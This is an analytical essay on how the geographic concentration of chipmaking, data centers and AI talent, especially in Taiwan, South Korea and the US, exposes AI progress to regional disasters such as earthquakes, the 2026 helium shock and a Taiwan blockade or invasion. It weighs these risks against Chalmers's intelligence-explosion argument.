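# Geographic Concentration of AI Labs, Talent and Computing Power: Could a Regional Catastrophe Halt AI Progress?

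## The claim and the terms it needs

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, data centers and skilled people, each concentrated in a few places. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips, the United States has a large part of the world's data-center capacity, and many leading companies and researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area. The argument is that an earthquake, a war or some other disaster in one of these places could stop AI progress. This would also prevent an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors.

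The counterclaim is that the clustering matters less than it seems. Researchers have published much of what they know, anyone can download capable models, and labs in several countries work at or near the best level. If a catastrophe stopped work in one region, it would resume in another.

Both positions concern a regional catastrophe, a disaster that destroys or disables one region while most of the world's economy keeps working. A worldwide nuclear war is a separate case and easier to judge, because it would halt AI research along with nearly everything else.

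### How an AI model comes to exist

The process starts with a chip design. An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Its thousands of cores work in parallel on the matrix multiplications that make up most of this computation. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy, 2026) puts the speed gain over an ordinary processor at several orders of magnitude. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design work.

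A manufacturer then makes the chip in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The largest maker of advanced chips is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A leading-edge fab, one that makes the most advanced chips, costs tens of billions of dollars. Carpinelli and colleagues note that its engineers also need specialized know-how to tune the process until the yield, the share of usable chips, is high enough to be profitable. Much of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which people and teams hold but documents do not convey.

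A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking several memory dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and placing the stack beside the processor. Advanced packaging is the step that joins processor dies and memory stacks into one finished AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats memory and packaging as no less important than the processor die, since packaging determines bandwidth, power use, heat and how many finished units work.

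Server makers build the finished chips into racks, and the racks go into data centers with large power supplies, cooling and fast networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of these buildings and rent out the computing capacity. Their customers include frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the best level anyone has reached. In a training run, a lab uses many chips to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In deployment, the lab runs the trained model for its users, which takes more chips.

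The weights are only a file. Some developers publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run or modify a model with open weights. Copies on other continents would survive the loss of the lab that trained the model, but they would still need chips to run on.

Compute is the computing power available for AI. It is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The stock is the compute already installed, and the flow is the new compute produced each year. A disaster at a fab cuts the flow but not the stock, so existing models stay in service and labs can keep training with the chips they have. If a disaster hits a cluster of data centers instead, part of the stock is lost, but the fabs keep making replacements.

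### What each side can point to

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares in percent. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

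| Layer | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography (the machines that print the circuits) | 10,000 | 1 |

This table partly supports both sides. Models and cloud services come from a fair number of providers, as the counterclaim says, but the physical steps behind them depend on very few. For these five layers, however, the index counts companies without accounting for where their plants are. Three memory makers with plants in the same valley would be more exposed to an earthquake than a single maker with plants on three continents. The scores therefore show where to look for a geographic weak point but do not establish that one exists.

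Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave one of the clearest published versions of the claim in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They expected that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would delay by years the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Other fabs would have no spare capacity, and it takes time to move a chip design to a different manufacturing process or bring a new production line up to a decent yield. The claim applies only if the invasion comes before the world has built enough computing hardware for such AI, because losing the flow of new hardware matters less once the stock is large.

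The same essay also supports the counterclaim, at least over a longer period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that war would not derail AI development at 70 percent for a deadline of 2043 and 90 percent for a deadline of 2100. The later deadline has better odds because a war could delay the work for decades and still leave time to finish it. These figures are their own judgments, and they said that forecasts of war are hard to base on quantitative analysis. Many forecasts omit the risk of war. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes AI forecasters for tending to assume that any conflict with China would be about AI, when one could easily begin earlier and for other reasons.

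The best evidence for the counterclaim is that capable developers already work in more than one country. Carpinelli and colleagues list major labs in the United States and China, plus Mistral in France. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, describes Chinese open models as close in performance to the leading proprietary ones at a fraction of the cost.

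Even if knowledge survives, people still need equipment to use it. An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, considers what would happen if research went on after the loss of every fab. Engineers would be making chips by hand in tiny batches, each advance would cost more than the last, and the knowledge "would be sterile". This scenario is more extreme than any regional catastrophe, which would leave some fabs standing. The essay also explains why there are so few fabs. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and producers make better chips at lower cost as their cumulative output grows, so the industry keeps consolidating. By one count from 2012, 20 manufacturers could make chips at an old generation of the technology and only five at the newest. Those figures are dated, but the "tens of billions" that Carpinelli and colleagues give for a modern fab fits the trend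 of rising costs.

### Chalmers's argument and the clause "absent defeaters"

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a better one still. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters. "AI" means artificial intelligence at the human level or above.
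2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. Thorstad counts Chalmers's work among the extended philosophical defenses of what Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis. In the argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a delay of some years may not count against the premises.

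Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". He did not define it as anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because his conclusion would then be almost trivially true. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for instance, would make the argument fail but would not count as a defeater.

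In a footnote, Chalmers divides defeaters into two groups. He reasons that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favorable. Motivational defeaters are cases where people aren't motivated enough, such as when they decide that superintelligence would be bad and choose not to build it. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a disaster. He adds that the distinction between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry, and that resource limitations could count as either. A world with designs for AI chips but no fab able to make them would be a borderline case.

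Chalmers's example of a disaster is nuclear war, which might set back technological capacity "enormously". He also mentions global warfare and a nanotechnological accident, either of which might end technological progress entirely. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers agreed that this might happen and said he was content with the conditional conclusion.

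All of these disasters are worldwide, or nearly so. A regional catastrophe would leave most of the world's engineers, money and laboratories in place, and probably most of the motivation too. Chalmers recalls a discussion at the West Point military academy, where the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI because a foreign power might then build it first. The same rivalry would give unharmed countries a reason to continue developing AI after a disaster hit a competitor. A regional disaster is therefore a defeater, in Chalmers's sense, only if the region held something the rest of the world lacks and cannot replace in time.

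In 2010, Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI was software, so he had little reason to consider chip factories, and he didn't. Sixteen years later, Carpinelli and colleagues named computing resources and top talent as the largest costs of an AI lab.

### Four questions for every input

Whether the rest of the world could do without a region depends on the input. Four questions apply to each one:

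1. What share of the world's supply sits in one region?
2. How much of that share would a disaster destroy or disable?
3. How long does replacement take?
4. What can stand in meanwhile?

Some invented numbers show how the answers combine. Suppose one region makes half of the world's supply of a component, a disaster stops 80 percent of that production, and stockpiles and spare capacity elsewhere fill a quarter of the gap. The world is then short by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30 percent of normal output. If the shortfall lasts three years, the total loss is 0.9 of a year's normal output. A gradual recovery during those years would reduce the loss. If output had been growing fast before the disaster, the loss would be larger relative to that growth path.

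The calculation treats each input separately, and the inputs to an AI chip do not replace one another. With 30 percent less high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers can finish roughly 30 percent fewer AI chips of the same design, however many processor dies they have. Akimitsu argues that a scarce upstream input is usually a small part of the final cost, so buyers can absorb even a steep price rise, and the real danger is being unable to get any. He cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for their customers, concentrated where the input is specific and hard to substitute.

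The size of a disaster is a poor guide to its effects. *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024) notes that the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times larger than the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. Pinatubo did some $374 million of economic damage, while the Icelandic eruption cost the world economy $5 billion because its ash closed European airspace. The paper uses the term "pinch points" for places where critical systems cluster near a hazard. One is northern Taiwan, where ash from the Tatun volcanoes could close the port of Taipei and cut the power to TSMC's plants. The paper does not estimate how likely this is.

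Estimates differ most on how long replacement would take. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate of 20 months for rival firms to catch up with TSMC, and another of perhaps 15 years, which assumes the loss of Taiwan's entire chip industry. Because the answer depends heavily on what the disaster takes away, three kinds of loss need separate treatment.

An interruption leaves a site intact but unable to work because it lacks electricity, materials, transport or staff. It ends when whatever was missing returns. In 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan cut nine submarine cables and caused near-total internet outages in the region. According to Mani and colleagues, eleven ships needed 49 days to restore the cables. The cables were wrecked, but the businesses that relied on them suffered an interruption of some weeks.

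Destruction means the loss of buildings and machines. Recovery requires construction, new equipment and a gradual return to a good yield. This takes much longer than restoring power.

Permanent loss of know-how occurs when the people who can run the process die, scatter or refuse to work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include all three kinds of loss in their list of ways an invasion could stop Taiwan's chip output. Fabs might run out of neon gas or spare parts, or a supplier might remotely disable the software in their machines. Fighting or sabotage might wreck them. TSMC's employees might also refuse to work, in which case Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that newcomers could reach an economic yield, even with every machine in place. They also list outcomes in which nothing breaks, such as TSMC continuing to make chips but shipping them to Chinese customers. A lab in California would then lose its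 supply just as it would if the fabs were destroyed.

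## Where AI chips are made and what has interrupted production

The materials, machines and parts for one AI chip come from at least six countries. At several steps of production, a single town or company supplies most of the world, and nearly all of the most advanced work happens in Taiwan.

### From quartz to finished chip

The chip supply chain begins with quartz. Wafer makers melt silicon in a crucible at more than 1,400 °C, dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull out one large crystal, which they slice into wafers. The crucible has to keep its shape and release almost no impurities, so its makers line it with very pure quartz sand. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, dig most of this sand near Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Estimates of the town's share of the world's high-purity quartz range from 70 to 90 percent. Solar panel makers need the same kind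 of crucible. Synthetic quartz can replace the natural sand, but at a higher price.

Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply about half of the world's silicon wafers. Japan also makes roughly half of all photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records a circuit pattern on the wafer, according to rootnodes's essay *The Geography of Compute*. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, builds most of the machines that apply and develop the coating.

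Fabs print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the only company that builds the machines for this. According to rootnodes, each machine is the size of a bus and costs more than $200 million, and ASML makes about forty a year for three serious customers. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors in Oberkochen and has no competitor.

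Most of these machines go to TSMC, which makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that calculate rather than store data. Its main Taiwanese fabs are in clusters along the west coast, at Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung. The Tainan cluster makes 5- and 3-nanometer chips, the generations used for current AI chips. (The nanometer figures name generations of the technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, in smaller volumes.

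High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from South Korea. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put SK Hynix at 57 percent of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung at 22 percent and Micron at 21 percent. The squares of these shares add up to 4,174, the concentration index that Akimitsu gives for this layer. Micron is an American company, but it has made its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan, so most of its supply has also come from East Asia.

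Advanced packaging connects the processor to the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the dies sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon whose wiring links them. This layer has a concentration index of 8,100, equivalent to a single supplier holding 90 percent of the market. TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan and has flown wafers there from Arizona to be packaged.

### Why the plants sit close together

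Yield is a large part of the explanation. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and the share of dies without any defect is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. The processor die of an Nvidia H100 measures about 8.1 square centimeters, and a wafer holds roughly 60 of them. Suppose a fab has 0.1 defects per square centimeter. Then 44 percent of the dies are flawless, or about 27 per wafer. With 0.3 defects, only 9 percent are, or about five per wafer. Two fabs with identical machines could therefore differ fivefold in output. (The defect rates here are invented, and designers soften the effect by including spare cores, so that a die with a flaw may still be usable.)

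Engineers lower D by tracing defects to a particular machine, chemical or setting in a process of more than a thousand steps. They learn fastest when they process many wafers and work near colleagues who have seen the same fault. To illustrate the value of having engineers on call, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. would be fixed the next morning in the United States but at 2 a.m. in Taiwan.

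Suppliers settle near the fabs for similar reasons. Kumamoto, on the Japanese island of Kyushu, has chip plants run by TSMC, Sony, Renesas and Mitsubishi Electric, and Tokyo Electron builds chipmaking machines there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *日本熊本地震后 当地半导体厂正陆续恢复生产* (2026) gives water as the main reason the industry developed there. Fabs use huge amounts of ultrapure water, mainly to wash wafers. The volcanic rock around Mount Aso holds enough clean groundwater to supply nearly all of the local tap water. Makers of materials and components followed the fabs to the area.

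rootnodes attributes the clusters in Taiwan and South Korea to policy and to a change in how engineers design chips. Through the 1970s, designers drew each layout for one company's manufacturing process. In 1979 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published design rules that did not depend on the process, which eventually let companies design chips without owning a fab. Taiwan's government put about $100 million into the new TSMC in 1987 to manufacture for such companies. A 1986 trade agreement with the United States set a minimum price for Japanese firms' memory chips. South Korean firms could charge less, and their share of the market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose from 5 to 40 percent. The US share of global chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to barely 12 percent by the early 2020s.

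Chipmaking is concentrated where it is because of about forty years of investment. Governments can change this, and several are paying to do so, but the know-how takes years to build. Companies in a cluster also face the same hazards. An earthquake that stops a fab may stop the nearby toolmaker and chemical plant at the same time.

### Earthquakes and a hurricane

An earthquake can halt a fab without damaging the building. Lithography machines align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometers, and engineers have to check and recalibrate them after strong shaking. Wafers inside a machine at the time may crack or spend too long in a chemical, and the quartz tubes in furnaces can break. If the power also fails, the fab may lose much of its work in progress.

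Taiwan and Japan have frequent earthquakes, so there is a record of how earthquakes affect chip production. The table also includes the one storm that hit an important supplier of raw material.

| Event | Magnitude | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-Chi, Taiwan, September 1999 | 7.6 | several hundred million dollars across the industry | about a week for power, some weeks for full output |
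| Hualien, Taiwan, April 2024 | 7.2 | NT$3 billion (about US$92 million) at TSMC | 3 days |
| Hurricane Helene, Spruce Pine, September 2024 | – | all quartz output while the mines were shut | about 2 weeks until the first restart |
| Tainan area, Taiwan, January 2025 | 6.4 | NT$5.3 billion (about US$160 million) at TSMC | some days |
| Kumamoto, Japan, July 2026 | 7.1 | about US$14 million for a week's halt at TSMC's fab | 6 days |

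The Chi-Chi earthquake killed more than 2,400 people. Its epicenter was about 110 kilometers from Hsinchu, where most of Taiwan's fabs then stood. The fabs survived, but the earthquake wrecked a switching station and transmission towers in central Taiwan, which cut off electricity to the north. The government gave the Hsinchu science park priority when power came back. Memory prices rose sharply in the meantime, although the loss came mostly from interrupted production rather than physical damage.

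By 2024 the industry was much better prepared. TSMC told investors that more than 70 percent of its machines were running again within ten hours of the Hualien earthquake, and all of them by the end of the third day. None of its EUV machines was damaged. It scrapped some wafers but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter. Even if every TSMC fab had stopped for all three days, the company would have lost 0.8 percent of a year's output.

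The 2025 earthquake was 0.8 lower in magnitude, which corresponds to roughly one-sixteenth of the energy, yet TSMC's loss was almost twice as large. The epicenter was much closer to the Tainan fabs, where TSMC makes some of its most valuable wafers. The earthquake affected tens of thousands of wafers, according to press reports. The loss of NT$5.3 billion was still only about 0.6 percent of the company's revenue for the quarter.

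Stronger shaking has kept Japanese plants shut for much longer. After the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, Renesas needed nearly three months to restart its damaged Naka plant northeast of Tokyo, and customers sent workers to help. Sony's image sensor plant in Kumamoto took more than a month to resume wafer processing after the earthquakes of April 2016 and reached full operation only in the summer. Both companies had to repair buildings and machines.

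Hurricane Helene hit a much narrower bottleneck, the quartz mines at Spruce Pine. It brought about two feet of rain there in late September 2024, and both quartz companies stopped work. Floods damaged roads, the railway and power lines more than the plants. Sibelco had restarted production and shipments by about October 10, and The Quartz Corp followed. No chip shortage resulted. Quartz sand keeps indefinitely, and the crucible and wafer makers had their own stocks, so a stoppage of a few weeks at the mines was unlikely to affect the fabs. A collapse of the mines or processing plants would have tested the supply chain more severely.

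The Kumamoto earthquake of July 28, 2026 caused the latest interruption. *Huge Kumamoto Quake Disrupts Chip Production in Kyushu* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported stoppages at semiconductor plants across the island. TSMC evacuated its fab in the town of Kikuyo and confirmed the same day that the building was safe. Finding out how the shaking had affected the machines took several more days, according to *日 강진에 멈춘 TSMC 구마모토 1공장, 생산 정상화…반도체 공장 속속 재개* (김, 2026). TSMC announced on August 3 that the fab was back to normal (*TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

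The neighboring plants recovered at different speeds. TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026) reports that Renesas restarted one plant on the evening after the earthquake and planned to restart another on August 5. Tokyo Electron found no major damage and planned to restart on August 3. Sony began a gradual restart on August 4 and expected to return to its earlier output by mid-August, two to three weeks after the earthquake.

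The six-day recovery is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a worse earthquake or at a more important fab. An earthquake's intensity is the strength of shaking at a given place, whereas its magnitude reflects the energy released at the source. *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (Chen, 2026) reports an intensity of 7, the top of the Japanese scale, in the towns of Uki and Hikawa. TSMC's fab recorded 5+, three steps lower. Even that shaking neared the fab's seismic limits, according to TrendForce's *Kumamoto Quake Hits JASM Fab, Impact Limited* (2026). A fab in Uki might have fared much worse. Kikuyo also kept its water and electricity, which Hsinchu lost in 1999.

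The AI industry does not depend on the fab, either. TrendForce's *7.1 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) puts its capacity at 20,000 wafers a month, less than 3 percent of TSMC's total, all in the older 28- to 12-nanometer generations, which do not require EUV machines. Focus Taiwan's *Japan quake seen having limited impact on TSMC Q3 revenue* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that a week's halt would cost about $14 million, or 0.03 percent of TSMC's quarterly revenue. By the same figures, a week without any production at TSMC would cost around $3.5 billion. A halt in Kumamoto will matter more once TSMC's second fab there begins making 3-nanometer chips, which is planned for 2028.

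Some damage may also take months to appear. A wafer usually takes four to five months to become a finished product (권 and 황, 2026, *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*), so a fab can be running normally before anyone knows whether its yield has suffered. Other plants had little spare capacity, even for old technology. TrendForce notes that the TSMC plant serving as Sony's backup was already near capacity.

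### The helium and gas shock of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, largely stopped. The East Asian fabs that make AI chips were thousands of kilometers from the fighting, but the Gulf had been supplying Taiwan and South Korea with fuel for their power plants and a gas essential to chipmaking.

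By April 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium. *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), published that month by the research group Epoch AI, considers what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It concludes that the war would probably still not interrupt the production of AI chips.

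Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. Epoch AI estimates that the electricity cost TSMC about $3 billion, or roughly 3 percent of its revenue.

The analysis also shows how the profit on a single chip is divided. If Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 with a gross margin of 75 percent, it keeps $30,000 and pays $10,000 to its suppliers, mainly TSMC. With an operating margin of 50 percent, TSMC spends $5,000 and earns $5,000. If electricity is 3 percent of TSMC's revenue, it accounts for about $300 of the $10,000. At ten times the price, electricity would cost $3,000, and TSMC would still earn $2,300 on the chip without charging Nvidia more. Nvidia could also easily pay more. Epoch AI therefore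 thinks power prices would have to rise by well over ten times to threaten the fabs.

A government short of fuel may ration electricity as well as face high prices. Epoch AI expects Taiwan and South Korea would cut off other businesses before their chip fabs, and that the United States might step in to keep Taiwan supplied. Both expectations are reasonable, but they are guesses about politics. Taiwan's government said that a major LNG producer, which it did not name, had promised to meet Taiwan's needs.

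Helium looked like the more serious problem. Fabs use it to cool wafers from below while machines etch circuits into them, and to flush out toxic residue after washing. Qatar separates it from natural gas, so production stopped when the country's gas plants did. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, just before the war, up from 46 percent four years earlier. South Korea got about two-thirds of its helium from Qatar.

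Chipmakers can store only about six weeks' supply of helium, because it travels as a liquid near absolute zero in insulated containers that slowly warm up. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes about 200 of these containers stranded at the strait. Phil Kornbluth, an industry consultant, compared the coming shortage to a tsunami still far out at sea and expected that repositioning and refilling the containers could take months.

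The argument against alarm was again that chipmakers could afford the helium. The US Geological Survey's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026) estimates a base price of about $12 per cubic meter for 2025. Pyziur and Sawoski (2026) put Qatar's output at 63 million cubic meters, or 35 percent of the world's supply, which implies a total of 180 million. They attribute 17 percent of demand to chips, flat-panel displays and fiber-optic cable together, while a source cited by Epoch AI attributes 24 percent to chips alone. At those shares, chipmakers worldwide would use about 30 to 43 million cubic meters a year, worth $370 million to $520 million at the base price. TSMC's quarterly revenue is about a hundred times as much.

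The remaining helium would also be enough for chipmakers. If the world loses 33 of every 100 units, 67 remain, and chipmakers need at most 24. For them to get that much, other users, including hospitals with MRI scanners, laboratories and rocket makers, would have to manage with about two-fifths less than before.

### What happened to chip production

*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. TSMC had contracts with several suppliers and was recycling 80 to 90 percent of its helium. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected its extra supply measures to lower its quarterly margin by about half a percentage point. In June, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that helium spot prices had more than doubled early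 in the war but that the feared shortage never reached the fabs.

Iran lifted its blockade of the Strait of Hormuz in June but declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). No tanker carrying Qatari LNG visibly passed through in August, though MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reported that traffic was picking up in September. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30 percent of the world's helium was still cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told the program that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

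Much of this evidence comes from chipmakers, who have reason to reassure investors, but some companies have reported problems. *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* quotes a sales manager at VAT, a Swiss supplier of components to the industry, who said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. These accounts suggest some strain among smaller firms but do not point to a loss of AI chips. A large loss would be hard to hide for eight months while customers were asking for every chip they could get.

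New supply routes helped. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Stored helium also helped. Unlike liquid helium in containers, compressed helium gas keeps for years in underground salt caverns. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's told Petroni and Orru that existing caverns held more than the chip industry uses in a year. One of them, in Beaumont, Texas, can hold 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic meters). If full, it would supply all chipmakers for at least two years.

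The caverns make it harder to tell how well the industry would cope with a permanent loss. Six weeks of stock could not have lasted chipmakers until November, so they must have been getting new deliveries. But some of that helium may have come from storage, which will eventually run out. The damage in Qatar will last longer than the closure. Iranian strikes hit the gas complex at Ras Laffan, and Cabral (2026), in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, reports that the damaged LNG units should restart by mid-2029. That is more than three years after the attack, even though Qatar is wealthy and has strong reasons to repair them quickly.

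### When a high bid is not enough

Chipmakers can secure a scarce material by outbidding other buyers only if there are other buyers to displace and the sellers are free to sell. Helium met both conditions in 2026. Chipmakers used 17 to 24 percent of the supply, so the world could lose three-quarters of its helium and they could still cover their needs by outbidding every other buyer.

The second condition, that governments allow helium exports, was less secure. Russia introduced export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*. China temporarily banned exports from July 10, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East's supply problems to ease quickly. These restrictions did limited harm because neither country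 was a main supplier to Taiwan or South Korea. Similar restrictions by the United States would have been far more serious, because the region had just switched to American helium. The United States has strong reasons to keep Asian fabs running, but the supply still depends on its export policy, and chipmakers cannot guarantee it by paying more.

Transport and purity also limit supply. According to Tom's Hardware, chipmakers get priority when supplies are short, but priority cannot solve a physical shortage. A fab in Hsinchu cannot use cheap gas from Texas if the special containers needed to ship it are stuck in the Gulf. Fabs also have to test a material from a new supplier before using it on valuable wafers. This takes longest for chemicals like photoresist, which suppliers adapt to a particular process.

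As with helium, losing a region that supplies some of the other inputs would raise prices, set off a scramble for transport and leave other users short. If Spruce Pine closed for good, chipmakers could outbid the solar industry for the remaining quartz or buy synthetic material. Tom's Hardware pointed out during the war that South Korea buys 90 percent of its imported bromine, which fabs use to form circuits, from Israel. But bromine is a common chemical with other producers and many other users.

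Memory makers can shift some production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies can outbid phone and computer makers for capacity. In June 2026, TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, expected PC makers to respond to the shortage by using less memory and lowering their specifications. This flexibility would soften a partial loss of supply for the AI industry. It would help little if an earthquake or a war disabled the main South Korean plants, which also make much of the ordinary memory.

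Nobody outside the chip industry buys EUV lithography machines, so in a shortage chipmakers could not outbid other users, as they can for helium. They could only bid against one another for machines already built. There were signs of this problem in 2026 even without a disaster. TSMC is the most profitable manufacturer in the industry, but *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports Wei's complaint that it could not get enough equipment for advanced chips because the equipment makers were themselves waiting for components.

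A fire that destroyed ASML's assembly halls or Zeiss's mirror works would therefore stop the supply of new EUV machines at any price until someone rebuilt the plant. The machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would keep printing wafers for as long as spare parts and service engineers were available. The industry would first lose its ability to expand, and would lose existing output only as machines wore out. If the fabs themselves were destroyed, their output would end at once. The few leading-edge plants left elsewhere could not replace the lost chips, which would be more than 90 percent of world supply, however much Nvidia offered to pay.

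## Losing Taiwan's chip output: likelihood and time to replace

TSMC makes and packages most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, the region whose loss most analysts think could slow AI by years. A blockade, an invasion or an extreme earthquake could stop production there, and how soon it resumed would depend on what survived.

### What each disaster would leave intact

| Disaster | Buildings and machines | Engineers | Supplier links |
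|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | intact | in place | cut until the blockade ends |
| Invasion | disabled, perhaps destroyed | mostly alive, but perhaps in uniform, abroad or under occupation | cut, perhaps for good if China wins |
| Extreme earthquake | wrecked in the worst-hit cluster | mostly alive and free to work | open again once ports, roads and power return |

In a blockade, Chinese ships would keep merchant vessels from reaching Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 rounds of a wargame about such a blockade. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes an opening in which coast guard and militia vessels board and seize ships bound for the island. The fabs would be undamaged but would soon run short of power and materials. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas for its power plants, and chipmakers hold about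 six weeks' worth of helium.

Once the blockade ended, the machines and the people who run them would still be there. Nobody has restarted a whole cluster of leading-edge fabs after months without supplies, so the recovery time is uncertain. Renesas needed nearly three months to repair and restart a plant damaged by the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Taiwan's fabs wouldn't need that kind of repair, so a few months is a fair guess. There would also be strong pressure to end the blockade quickly. The Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion (Hunter, 2023, *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions may trigger*).

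An invasion would probably stop the fabs even if no missile hit them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The company relies on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Hunter that keeping the fabs running without these imports would be extraordinarily difficult.

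Most of the engineers would survive a war. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a scenario, explicitly not a prediction, in which Chinese forces withdraw after several months of heavy fighting. Taiwan loses about 50,000 soldiers and 50,000 civilians, and the civilian deaths amount to about 0.2 percent of its 23 million people. At that rate, TSMC would lose fewer than 200 of its more than 80,000 employees, though the toll would be higher if the fabs were targets or many engineers were called up to fight.

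The outcome of the war would therefore matter more to the chip industry than the number of deaths. If the invasion failed, TSMC's staff could repair the fabs with help from every supplier. If it succeeded, the engineers might be unable to leave or unwilling to work, and foreign suppliers would probably refuse to send parts.

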